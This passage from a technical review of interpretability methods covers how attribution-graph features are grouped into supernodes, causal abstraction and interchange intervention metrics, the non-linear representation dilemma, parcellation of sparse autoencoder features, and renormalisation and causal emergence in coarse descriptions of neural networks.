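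To make these graphs readable, Mazur and colleagues add up a feature's contributions over all positions. If $A_{(i,p) \to t}$ is the contribution of feature $i$ at position $p$ to a target feature $t$, the merged edge is

$$\bar{A}_{i \to t} = \sum_p A_{(i,p) \to t}$$

This grouping reduced the number of nodes by a factor of about 12 for image targets and 6 for text targets. The total effect stays the same, but opposite effects can cancel, as in the edge scores that Haklay and colleagues studied. Pruning may then delete a feature that matters at several positions.

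The sum also discards location, so each merged node keeps a map of where its feature is active. On the prompt "A red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph for a "red" feature contains features for "left" but not for "right". The maps show that these "left" features are active on the words "red house on the left". When the two objects change sides, features for "right" replace them. However, the maps record activity rather than contributions, so they can show that a feature is active in two places but not that its effects there cancel.

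Mazur and colleagues merge positions only after they have expanded the graph, so cancellation can't stop the search from finding a feature. They say cancellation did not seem to be the limiting factor for the targets they studied, but they report no measurement of it. Haklay and colleagues found that preventing cancellation changed 17 per cent of the highest-ranked edges on the names task in GPT-2 Small. A similar check on Mazur and colleagues' graph would be simple, requiring only a comparison between the absolute value of each merged edge and the sum of the absolute contributions behind it.

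### Do groups carry over to other prompts?

Some groups also work on prompts other than the one where researchers found them. Lindsey and colleagues took California features from the Oakland prompt and used them to change the answer on the Dallas prompt. Birardi and Paulo made similar swaps for thousands of pairs with the same template. The swaps worked poorly for some states, including Nevada, Maine and Vermont, perhaps because the model seldom ranks their capitals first even without intervention.

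These experiments transfer groups, but people supply the general role that connects them. Birardi and Paulo specify in advance that each question has an input, an intermediate step and an answer. Their method does not infer from the activations that "Texas" in one graph corresponds to "California" in another.

ADAG builds one set of groups for a whole dataset, but it has a similar difficulty with units that never occur together. It defines the similarity of two neurons as zero if no circuit contains both. In the toy network, neurons 1 and 2 might do the same job on different prompts and yet have zero similarity. The clustering could still group them if both were similar to a third neuron.

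Groups are more likely to recur when only the wording changes. Arora and colleagues applied ADAG to about 150 versions of a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. The model gave harmful advice in 28 per cent of its responses to the base prompt. Setting a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised this to 88 per cent, although 21 per cent of the responses became incoherent. The model gave harmful advice less often on wordings where this group contributed more to the output (a correlation of −0.70). The same wordings had been used to form the groups, so this correlation wasn't tested on new prompts.

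The grouping rules have to carry over from one domain to another. Birardi and Paulo developed theirs on state capitals and applied them unchanged to books, products and paintings, where success rates ranged from 19 to 78 per cent. Those domains have no human-made groups for comparison, so the low rates could come from the rules, the graphs or the transcoder. All four domains consist of two-step factual questions in English, and the method's treatment of function words did not transfer cleanly to French.

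Arithmetic is a harder test because the steps have no obvious names. The addition circuits in Haiku, for example, work out the last digit and the approximate size of a sum along separate paths. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts and obtained 1,885 groups, but only 12 had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most of the others were named after particular digits, the plus sign or numbers in general. The groups were still coherent, even though they didn't show how the model adds. On a sample of 20 graphs from these prompts, a language model could pick out the feature that belonged to a group from ten candidates 87 per cent of the time.

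## When do a fine and a coarse description agree?

Researchers who replace hundreds of features with a few supernodes claim that the smaller graph still describes what the model does. Causal abstraction makes this claim precise. It treats both descriptions as causal models, in which each variable has a rule for computing its value from other variables. The two agree if changing something in the fine model has the same result as the matching change in the coarse one. The theory comes from general research on causality, where the fine model might describe the molecules of a gas and the coarse one its temperature and pressure.

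### Two routes to one result

The basic definition of agreement comes from *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) and uses two maps. The first, $\tau$, turns each state of the fine model into a state of the coarse one, for instance by adding up the activations of a group of neurons. The second, $\omega$, turns interventions on the fine model into interventions on the coarse one. An intervention fixes one or more variables at chosen values, regardless of what their usual rules would give.

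Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the fine ("low-level") model and $\mathcal{H}$ the coarse ("high-level") one, and let $\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)$ be the values of all the variables in $\mathcal{L}$ after intervention $i$. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if

$$\tau\bigl(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\bigr) = \text{Run}\bigl(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\bigr)$$

for every intervention $i$ that the researcher allows. This version, for models without randomness, follows Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. In Rubenstein and colleagues' original, both sides are probability distributions.

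In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) require two procedures to give the same result. In the first, we intervene on the fine model, run it and summarise the outcome with $\tau$. In the second, we translate the intervention with $\omega$ and run the coarse model under it. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the coarse model must also predict the fine model's ordinary behaviour.

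### Adding two neurons together

Suppose two neurons have activations $a$ and $b$, and we group them as $A = a + b$. Setting $A = 3$ in the coarse model could correspond to many settings of the neurons, including (1, 2) and (2, 1). The grouping works only if all these settings have the same effect.

| Output of the fine model | Value at (1, 2) | Value at (2, 1) | Does $A = 3$ have a single effect? |
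|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| $a - b$ | −1 | 1 | No |
| $2a + b$ | 4 | 5 | No |

If a coarse description keeps only the sum $A = a + b$, the rule "output = $A$" is exact when the output is $a + b$. But no rule based on $A$ alone can be right when the output is $a - b$, because the same value of $A$ can lead to opposite results.

In the third case, $a$ and $b$ are equal on every prompt in a dataset. Then $A$ is $2a$ and the output is $3a$, so the rule "output = $1.5A$" predicts the output perfectly. When we set $A$ to 3, the rule predicts 4.5, but the actual output is 4 at one of the two settings in the table and 5 at the other. More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error, because $a$ and $b$ would still be equal on every prompt.

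Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, averages can validly replace groups of variables if every fine cause has the same total effect on the fine outputs. Here the effects of $a$ and $b$ are 1 and 1 in the first case, 1 and −1 in the second, and 2 and 1 in the third, so only the first case meets this condition. With several output neurons, $a$ and $b$ could affect different ones and still meet it, as long as their total effects are equal and the coarse model averages the outputs too.

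They also give a medical example of the second case. Researchers once thought that total cholesterol was an important factor in heart disease and put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. In some experiments higher cholesterol increased the risk, and in others it reduced the risk. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL. The current consensus is that LDL is harmful and HDL is protective, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects. A supernode that combines features for and against the same answer has the same flaw.

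In both failed cases, a different summary of the same two neurons would work: $a - b$ in one and $2a + b$ in the other. The mistake was using the sum, rather than grouping the neurons. But if one later neuron depends on $a + b$ and another on $a - b$, no simple summary is enough, because together they determine $a$ and $b$ exactly. Whether a group is valid can therefore depend on which of its effects the coarse model includes.

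### Which interventions count?

Whether two models agree always depends on which interventions we allow. If we only set $a$ and $b$ to equal values, the rule "output = $1.5A$" is exact even when the output is $2a + b$. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that their own examples would fail if they allowed more interventions.

They also require $\omega$ to preserve the way interventions build on one another. Suppose $a$ is normally 1. Fixing $b$ at 0 makes $A$ equal to 1, and then fixing $a$ at 0 as well makes $A$ equal to 0. The second step adds to the first in the fine model, but the two steps would contradict each other in the coarse model if $\omega$ translated them as "set $A$ to 1" and "set $A$ to 0".

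Beckers and Halpern argue that even with this requirement the definition is too permissive. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and each model always starts from one fixed state, two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. A freely chosen $\omega$ can also hide differences between models. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive $\omega$ from $\tau$, so a fine intervention has a coarse counterpart only if it fixes some coarse variables at definite values and leaves the others free to take any value.

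In one of their examples, 99 people vote for or against a proposal, and the coarse model records the total votes in favour in each of three groups of 33. Fixing every vote in a group fixes its total. Fixing a single vote in favour only narrows the total to between 1 and 33. This intervention has no coarse counterpart, because an intervention in the coarse model either sets a total or leaves it free. Similarly, a graph of supernodes may make no definite prediction about what happens when a researcher ablates one member of a supernode.

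The version that Beckers and Halpern expect to be most useful is constructive abstraction. It divides the fine variables into non-overlapping sets $Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1}$. Each of the first $n$ sets determines one coarse variable, and the coarse model ignores the last set, which may be empty. If $z_k$ is the state of the variables in $Z_k$ and $v$ the state of the whole fine model, then

$$\tau(v) = \bigl(\tau_1(z_1),\ \tau_2(z_2),\ \dots,\ \tau_n(z_n)\bigr)$$

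Every intervention on the coarse variables must also have a counterpart in the fine model. A supernode graph has the right form for this, since each feature belongs to one group or to none. The graph is a constructive abstraction only if the two routes agree.

Some useful coarse descriptions can't be made by sorting the fine variables into separate sets, one for each coarse variable. Beckers and Halpern consider an object's velocity, height and mass as fine variables, and its kinetic and potential energy as coarse ones. Both energies depend on mass, so mass would have to belong to two sets. The same problem often arises with neurons. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so it would have to belong to both a "cat" group and a "car" group.

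### Swapping values between inputs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate constructive abstraction with a small hand-built network for a task called hierarchical equality. The network takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. An obvious algorithm computes $B_1$, which records whether the first pair matches, and $B_2$, which does the same for the second, and then compares them.

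If the objects in the first pair have codes $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, the network's first two hidden neurons compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1)$$

The neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0 if the objects match, and exactly one of them is 1 if they don't. Every neuron in the next layer gives them the same weight, so they affect it only through their sum, as in the $a + b$ case. We can therefore group the two neurons as $B_1$, which is 1 when $h_1 = h_2$ and 0 otherwise.

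This map works only for activations that some input can produce. No input makes both neurons 1. If we forced them to be 1, the map would classify the pair as matching because the activations are equal, but the later neurons would receive a sum of 2 and treat the pair as different.

An interchange intervention avoids such states by using only values from real inputs. We use activation patching to replace one group's activations on a base input with those from a source input, and make the corresponding replacement in the coarse model. Suppose both pairs match in the base, so the answer is yes, and the first pair doesn't match in the source. Replacing $B_1$ with its source value should change the coarse model's answer to no, and the network should also answer no when we replace the activations of $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their source values. Unlike ordinary patching, this method uses the coarse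 model to predict the result.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the coarse model give the same output:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,x')} \mathbf{1}\Bigl[\mathcal{L}\bigl(x;\ Z \leftarrow Z(x')\bigr) = \mathcal{H}\bigl(x;\ B \leftarrow B(x')\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the base, $x'$ the source, $Z$ the group of neurons and $B$ the coarse variable that stands for it. The bracket is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of pairs tested.

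A coarse model can score perfectly even when its grouping is bad. If the output is $2a + b$ and the two neurons are equal on every source input, each swap copies two equal values, so the coarse model's rule "output = $1.5A$" correctly predicts the effect of every swap. But the rule would be wrong if only one of the neurons were ablated, or on a new prompt where the neurons differ.

Trained networks also rarely have such neat groups. Geiger and colleagues report that, in an earlier study of a network trained on hierarchical equality, the researchers could not find sets of neurons that matched the algorithm. They did find a match after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer, which replaces the neurons with new variables that each combine several of them. For two neurons, one such rotation gives

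$$u = \frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a - b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If one later neuron depends on $a + b$ and another on $a - b$, we can't assign $a$ and $b$ to separate groups, but we can separate $u = a + b$ and $v = a - b$. The general procedure, which Geiger and colleagues call abstraction under translation, re-expresses the fine variables through a reversible map and then partitions the new variables.

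### Measuring partial agreement

Most coarse descriptions of a trained network will be approximate at best. For a single intervention, we can measure the error as the distance $D$ between the results of the two routes:

$$\text{error}(i) = D\Bigl(\tau\bigl(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\bigr),\ \text{Run}\bigl(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

A researcher then combines the errors, usually by taking the worst case or an average. Suppose again that the output is $2a + b$, the coarse rule is "output = $1.5A$" and we set $A$ to 3. If neither neuron can be negative, $a$ lies between 0 and 3 and the output is $3 + a$, while the rule predicts 4.5. The worst error is 1.5, and the average is 0.75 if all values of $a$ are equally likely. If we allow only settings with $a = b$, the error is zero. A low error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which interventions were allowed.

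*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests which measures can detect a bad explanation. It compares more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, several electronic circuits and a small transformer. Each system has a known coarse explanation, such as the gas laws for the gas, and the researchers built the map from fine to coarse variables by hand. They also made faulty versions by altering the model, the map or the conditions. A good measure should give the correct explanation an error near zero and the faulty ones a clearly higher error.

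Measures based on ordinary predictions, sensitivity to inputs or shared information did not reliably separate the two. Measures based on interventions did best, though some worked better than others. The researchers also built six small test cases in which the flaw shows up little or not at all in ordinary data. They compared interchange intervention accuracy with their own measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE), with and without a check on the parts the coarse model leaves out.

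| Flaw in the coarse explanation | Detected by IIA | Detected by CAE without the check | Detected by full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a resource that affects the outcome | No | No | Yes |
| It omits a backup path to the output | No | No | Yes |
| It gives an intermediate variable the wrong value | No | Yes | Yes |
| It treats a side effect as a cause of the output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is wrong about a state that no ordinary input produces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
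| It bypasses an intermediate cause | No | Yes | Yes |

The side-effect case resembles the $2a + b$ example. An input $x$ separately determines $m = 2x + 1$ and $y = 3x + 2$. In the faulty explanation, $m$ causes $y$ through the rule $y = 1.5m + 0.5$. This rule holds on all ordinary data, but changing $m$ directly has no effect on $y$.

CAE averages the error over randomly chosen interventions. In one version, it sets coarse variables to random values and then picks a random fine state that matches them. Because it could pick (1, 2) as well as (1.5, 1.5) for $A = 3$, it would detect the $2a + b$ problem, which we miss if we only swap values between real inputs. The full measure also disturbs the omitted variables at random, which shouldn't change anything if they are as irrelevant as the coarse model implies. This check matters for circuits because networks can contain backup routes, like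 the Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 Small.

About 30 interventions were enough to detect most faulty explanations, but rare errors take more. For programs that rank the items in a list, Méloux and colleagues tested an explanation that fails only when the first item is the smallest. The number of interventions needed to detect the error grew in proportion to the length of the list. In general, if an explanation is wrong on a fraction $p$ of cases, the number needed is proportional to $1/p$.

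These results are a better guide to how measures can fail than to how well CAE would work on a language model. The researchers who proposed CAE also designed the tests. Only two of the ten systems, a logic circuit and the gene network, have omitted variables, so most of the evidence for checking omitted variables comes from the small test cases. The transformer's weights came from a compiler that turns programs into networks, not from training. In a trained model, a randomly chosen fine state that matches a coarse setting may be one the model never enters, and an error there may not matter for its behaviour.

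Some flaws that interchange intervention accuracy misses are more serious than others. In the case of the wrong intermediate value, the fine model computes $m = 2x$ and then $m + 3$, while the coarse one computes $m = 3x$ and then $\tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$. Multiplying $m$ by 1.5 in the map $\tau$ would make the coarse model exact, so the flaw amounts to a choice of units. Missing a backup path is more serious because the path is part of the mechanism.

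### Chains of descriptions

Exact transformations can be composed, so if supernodes are an exact transformation of features, and a three-step algorithm is an exact transformation of the supernodes, then the algorithm is also an exact transformation of the features. Rubenstein and colleagues prove this for their definition of an exact transformation, and Beckers and Halpern prove it for a stricter one. The combined map applies one $\tau$ after the other. For example, if the output is $a + b + c + d$, we can group the neurons as $A = a + b$ and $C = c + d$, and then group those as $S = A + C$. The rule "output = $S$" is then exact for the original four neurons.

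Rubenstein and colleagues give no criterion for choosing among the exact descriptions of a system. Whether the fine and coarse levels agree is a separate question from whether the coarse level can have more causal power.

When the steps are only approximate, their errors can add up. For a fine model 1, an intermediate model 2 and a coarse model 3, Méloux and colleagues prove that

$$\text{CAE}_{1 \to 3} \;\le\; \text{CAE}_{1 \to 2} + \text{CAE}_{2 \to 3}$$

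The total error of two steps is at most the sum of their separate errors. Two steps with an error of 0.1 each can produce a total error of up to 0.2, although the errors may partly cancel. The proof uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and assumes that the interventions used to test the two steps match at the intermediate level. The bound doesn't hold in general for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of circuit faithfulness.

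An attribution graph involves a similar chain, from the original model to transcoder features, then to supernodes, and then to an explanation in words. If the transcoder misrepresents the model, the explanation can be wrong about the model even when it closely matches the supernodes. Instead of adding up the errors from each step, researchers can test the explanation directly on the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas features with California ones.

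### Can any network match any algorithm?

Allowing translations before grouping lets us find variables that are spread over many neurons. The problem is that it can also produce variables the circuit doesn't contain, as Geiger and colleagues illustrate with another circuit for hierarchical equality. The circuit has two internal variables. $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, and $D_2$ is the final answer, computed directly from all four objects. No variable records whether the second pair matches. But $D_1$ and $D_2$ together determine this, so a reversible map can replace $D_2$ with the missing variable $B_2$.

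After this translation, the circuit matches the algorithm that compares $B_1$ with $B_2$, but some simple interventions on the algorithm become complicated operations on the circuit. To set $B_1$, for example, an experimenter has to fix $D_1$ and change the rule for $D_2$ so that $D_2$ depends only on the second pair. It is debatable whether the circuit uses the algorithm or the missing step comes from the translation.

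Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm for its task if the map from activations to new variables (the "alignment map") can be any reversible function within each layer. The assumptions include that different inputs produce different hidden activations (input-injectivity) and that hidden activations can lead to every possible output (output-surjectivity). Geiger and colleagues summarise the conditions roughly as follows: the network gives the right answers, is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and has more or less reversible functions between its layers.

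Such a result is possible because a flexible enough map can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. If a layer's activations still identify the input, the map can recover the input, run the algorithm and record each intermediate value as a new variable. When the researcher changes one of these variables, the map can convert the new value back into activations that lead to the required output.

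The paper's experiments show that this also happens in practice. On indirect object identification, Sutter and colleagues reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy with untrained, randomly initialised language models. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. On hierarchical equality, non-linear maps exceeded 80 per cent accuracy in untrained networks. An earlier study with simpler maps had found the algorithm easier to locate in the first layer than in later ones, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps. Tests on small XOR networks had already matched two different algorithms to the same network, and Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that this problem gets much worse when the map is unrestricted.

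One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the problem doesn't arise under this restriction. A linear map can combine neurons but can't carry out a long calculation of its own. However, the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, though they know of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. A linear search would miss a variable stored non-linearly, while a more flexible search might find one that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

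The complexity of the map may still be informative. In the Pythia models, the maps needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training progressed, which would make sense if the models were gradually developing variables like those in the algorithm. Reporting accuracy at several levels of map complexity would therefore be more informative than reporting a single score.

Supernodes seem less vulnerable to the objection than maps trained to fit an algorithm. A transcoder learns its features without reference to the explanation researchers later propose, and partitioning those features into groups leaves researchers much less freedom than choosing an arbitrary function. But researchers choose the groups with an explanation in mind, so the objection still partly applies.

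Geiger and colleagues accept that a network matched to an algorithm by a complicated map implements that algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets someone control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. But they argue that such a match explains little unless it also helps to predict behaviour in new situations. If a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by judging whether the two items in each pair are the same, that method should also work for arrows pointing up or down. Likewise, a variable for "same" in a network should take the right value for kinds of objects that the researchers didn't use to find it. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a language model would handle altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

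A test of generalisation is stronger when the new inputs differ more from the ones used to fit the map. A powerful map that has learned to compare shapes could also succeed on shapes it hasn't encountered, even if the network doesn't compare them. Inputs of a different kind are harder for the map to handle on its own. Fitting the same type of map to an untrained copy of the network would be a further check, because if the map scores equally well there, its score isn't good evidence of anything the network learned.

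## Does a trained network have preferred scales of its own?

A coarse description is easier to defend if the network is organised at that scale. Anatomists divide the body into organs because cells within an organ work together more closely than cells in different organs. If a trained network had similar divisions, researchers could look for them instead of grouping components to suit an explanation.

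### Families, branches and a bump in the loss

The early evidence comes from vision models. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes families of neurons that do the same job for different values of a variable, such as orientation, size or hue. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a simple case, because one rule with the angle as a variable describes the circuits of the whole family. Unlike a supernode, which merges its members, a family preserves the differences in angle between them.

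Olah also discusses a 2021 study of branch specialisation by Voss and colleagues. Some vision networks split their layers into branches, and similar neurons, including whole families, tend to gather in the same branch. This pattern breaks down in later layers, and it depends on an architecture that already has branches. But in a smaller experiment from the same study, on a network without branches, the weights between neurons seemed to contain the same organisation, spread along several axes instead of a single division. Olah expects this wherever related features connect more strongly to one another than to unrelated ones.

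Language models show hints of families too, such as neurons that respond to a particular word in a particular language. But Olah thinks superposition hides most of their larger structure. Features that share neurons interfere least if they are unrelated, so a network does best to store unrelated features together. One neuron might serve both a cookery feature and a programming feature, and its weights would then seem to connect two separate parts of the network. Olah hopes the organisation will become visible once researchers can separate the features. Dictionaries have only partly achieved this, because the global weights between their features still contain a lot of interference.

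Induction heads, which continue repeated text, link scales in a different way. According to Olah, they can cause a visible bump in a language model's loss curve, even though the loss is an average over all kinds of text. They probably also explain an irregularity in the first study of scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training. The irregularity appears where the best models change from one layer to two, and a one-layer model can't form an induction head because the circuit needs a head in an earlier layer to copy information forward. Olah compares the irregularity to the failure of the ideal gas law when a gas condenses. A theory of molecules can predict that failure, and a theory of circuits might likewise predict where a smooth scaling law breaks down. But a small mechanism can affect the average loss even if the network has no organisation at scales in between.

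Olah argues for starting with small units because larger claims can be checked against them. Similarly, programmers seldom think in machine instructions, but they can translate a program into them when necessary. Searching from the top down is riskier. For example, just before the layer where a vision model detects dog heads, it already has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A linear probe can combine these into an accurate "dog head" signal, although the model has not yet formed that feature. Olah describes his hopes for larger structure as "extremely speculative and uncertain".

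### Grouping features into parcels

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for larger structure in language models by adapting a method from neuroscience to sparse autoencoder features. Neuroscientists divide the cortex into parcels according to how its regions respond to different tasks. The main map covers Gemma 2 2B, and the researchers also mapped Llama 3.1 8B and a larger Gemma model.

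They gave each model questions and answers from datasets that test 45 capabilities, and recorded how active each feature was, on average, in each sentence of the answers. Features that are active on the same sentences go into the same parcel, even if they belong to different layers. The cost of putting feature $j$, from layer $\ell_j$, into parcel $p$ is

$$J(j,p) = 1 - \cos(z_j, \mu_p) + 0.01\sum_\ell r_{p,\ell}\,|\ell - \ell_j|$$

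where $z_j$ is a compressed record of the feature's activity, $\mu_p$ is the parcel's average and $r_{p,\ell}$ is the share of the parcel's features that come from layer $\ell$. The last term slightly favours parcels whose features come from nearby layers.

To choose the number of parcels, Sun and colleagues tried every multiple of ten from 10 to 300. They scored each option on how well the features clustered (40 per cent of the score), how good the parcels' written descriptions were (30 per cent) and how little those descriptions overlapped (30 per cent). The score peaked at 270, which they interpret as a sign of organisation at an intermediate scale. The peak is weak evidence that the model itself has a preferred scale of 270 parcels, because 270 is close to the largest number they tried and 60 per cent of the score depends on descriptions that a language model wrote and helped to judge.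 Sun and colleagues say they used those judgements only to choose a level of detail, not to validate the map.

The parcels pass several tests. The texts that most activate a parcel have an average similarity of 0.638 to one another and 0.433 to the texts for other parcels, though this is expected because the method groups features that respond to the same texts. A harder test used the written descriptions to predict which parcels would be active on 40 held-out datasets. These predictions were better than those from random clusters or neurons.

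Interventions on parcels also change behaviour. Sun and colleagues compared cases where Gemma 2 2B refused a harmful request with cases where it complied, then strengthened the parcels that were more active when it refused and suppressed those that were more active when it complied. The refusal rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 38.3 to 98.6 per cent. A model that refused every request would score 100 per cent on this test, so the result is better evidence that the parcels influence refusal than that they isolate it. The result also doesn't show that one size of group is better than another, which would require repeating the interventions with, say, 50 and 1,000 parcels and comparing the results.

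Parcels in different models resemble one another to some extent. Sun and colleagues matched them by description and found that matched parcels had more strongly correlated activity than random pairs. Choosing the best match from many candidates makes this result easier to obtain, and models trained on similar text may respond to similar topics even if their internal organisation differs.

The map also leaves out many specific features. For Gemma, the method drops any feature that is active in 3 per cent of sentences or fewer, then removes the less selective half of the rest. A feature for Texas would probably be dropped at the first step, so the map can't show where it belongs. The method estimates connections between parcels by comparing the directions that features write with the directions that later features read. These estimates leave out attention and are subject to the same interference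 as other global weights. Sun and colleagues stress that parcels are not places in the network and that capabilities are not separate modules. They also want to test larger models and other architectures before deciding which parts of the organisation are general.

### Coarse-graining step by step

A map of parcels describes one level. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving through a series of levels and working out at each one which details no longer matter. The approach is based on renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to relate descriptions of a system at different scales.

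A textbook example is a row of tiny magnets, each pointing up ($s = 1$) or down ($s = -1$). Neighbours tend to point the same way, and the coupling $K$ measures how strong this tendency is. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to the product of $e^{K s_i s_{i+1}}$ over all neighbouring pairs. To get a coarser description, we remove every second magnet by summing over its two possible states. For a magnet $s_2$ between $s_1$ and $s_3$,

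$$\sum_{s_2 = \pm 1} e^{K s_2 (s_1 + s_3)} = 2\cosh\bigl(K(s_1+s_3)\bigr) = C\, e^{K' s_1 s_3}, \qquad K' = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\cosh 2K$$

where $C$ is a constant. The remaining magnets form a row of the same kind with a new coupling $K'$. If $K$ starts at 1, it falls to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11, so after a few steps the magnets are almost independent. Physicists call a quantity that shrinks in this way irrelevant. A weak external field that favours "up" nearly doubles in the first step, which makes it relevant. Someone who wants to predict the behaviour of a long row therefore has to know the field accurately, while the coupling matters less and less.

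Applying this to a network requires several choices that are often already settled in physics. Researchers must choose a set of features, an order from fine to coarse, an outcome to preserve, such as performance on a task, and a limit on the acceptable error. The choice of outcome matters because a feature can be relevant to one outcome and irrelevant to another. The method should then return a smaller set of features, rank them by their effect on the outcome, and bound the effect of everything it dropped.

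The hardest choice is how to order features from fine to coarse. Magnets have positions in space, but features have no obvious equivalent. Greenspan and colleagues consider image generators that work by removing noise to be the clearest case, because the amount of noise provides a scale. At high noise the model settles the overall composition, and at low noise it adds texture. For language models, they mention the main patterns of variation in the activations and the length of the context, since a topic lasts longer than a point of grammar. These scales needn't agree. The size of a sparse dictionary provides another scale, but the researcher chooses it, and it may not match any scale in the model.

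The property they most want is separation of scales, which means that fine details can vary without materially changing the coarse behaviour. We can write this as a condition. If $c$ is the coarse state, $f$ and $f'$ are any two allowed settings of the details, and $X$ is the outcome, then

$$\bigl|X(c,f) - X(c,f')\bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. The condition must hold for every allowed setting, including rare and harmful ones, so it is much stronger than a low average error. In the tiny language model that Turner, Wu and Batson studied, removing 70 per cent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. But an average increase of 0.01 could also come from one token in 1,000 on which the loss rises by 10 nats, making the right continuation about 22,000 times less likely.

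Details can also seem irrelevant until something else changes. The Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 Small take over only when the usual heads stop working, so a method that ranked heads by their ordinary effect might discard them. Greenspan and colleagues warn of a related problem with what physicists call dangerously irrelevant quantities, which shrink as the description gets coarser but still affect large-scale behaviour.

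Coarse-graining can also make a description more complicated. Removing magnets from a two-dimensional grid, unlike removing them from a row, creates interactions between magnets that are far apart. Deleting these interactions keeps the description simple but makes it inexact. A network's description could also become more complicated if merging features left a graph in which almost every group influences every other.

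Greenspan and colleagues present separation of scales as a goal, not as something they have shown in language models. They expect to establish it first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They call for future work to develop a toy model of how features combine across scales and a general tool for finding such structure in real networks. They also say that guarantees from idealised cases may weaken in realistic ones.

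### Can a coarse description carry more information?

Renormalisation coarsens a description while losing as little information as possible. Supporters of causal emergence go further and claim that a coarse description of a system can be more informative about its causes and effects than a complete fine one. Hoel and colleagues introduced the theory in 2013, and *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) sets out its connection to information theory.

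The theory relies on a measure called effective information. We set a system to each of its $n$ states equally often and ask how much each intervention tells us about the next state. If $P_i$ is the distribution of next states after we set the system to state $s_i$, and $E$ is the average of these distributions, then

$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P_i \,\|\, E\bigr)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here in bits. In a system without randomness, each state has a single successor, and its term is $\log_2(1/q)$, where $q$ is the share of all interventions that lead to that successor.

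Suppose a system has four states. A, B and C all go to A, and D goes to D.

| We set the system to | Next state | Share of interventions with that result | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3/4 | 0.415 |
| B | A | 3/4 | 0.415 |
| C | A | 3/4 | 0.415 |
| D | D | 1/4 | 2 |

The average is $(3 \times 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.811$ bits. Next, we group A, B and C into one state, G. Setting the system to G means choosing A, B or C at random, and the next state is always in G. Setting it to D always gives D. Each result follows half of the interventions, so each intervention provides $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. The coarse description therefore has more effective information than the fine one.

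Hoel explains such gains by splitting effective information into two factors:

$$EI = \log_2 n \times (\text{determinism} - \text{degeneracy})$$

Determinism is 1 when each state's successor is certain. Degeneracy is high when many states have the same successor. In the four-state system, determinism is 1 and degeneracy is 0.594, so the difference is 0.406 and the product is $2 \times 0.406 = 0.811$. Grouping lowers the first factor from 2 to 1 but raises the second from 0.406 to 1, so the product rises from 0.811 to 1.

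Randomness can have the same effect. In Hoel's version of the example, A, B and C each go to A, B or C at random, and D still goes to D. The fine description again has 0.81 bits and the grouped one has 1 bit, because the group's next state is certain even though each member's is not. If every state has its own unique successor, grouping can't produce a gain.

### The choice of interventions

An obvious objection is that the two descriptions were tested with different interventions. At the fine level, we set the system to D a quarter of the time. At the coarse level, we did so half of the time. If we use the same interventions for both, the gain disappears:

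| How often we choose each state | Fine description (bits) | Grouped description (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D: 1/4 each | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| A, B and C: 1/6 each; D: 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

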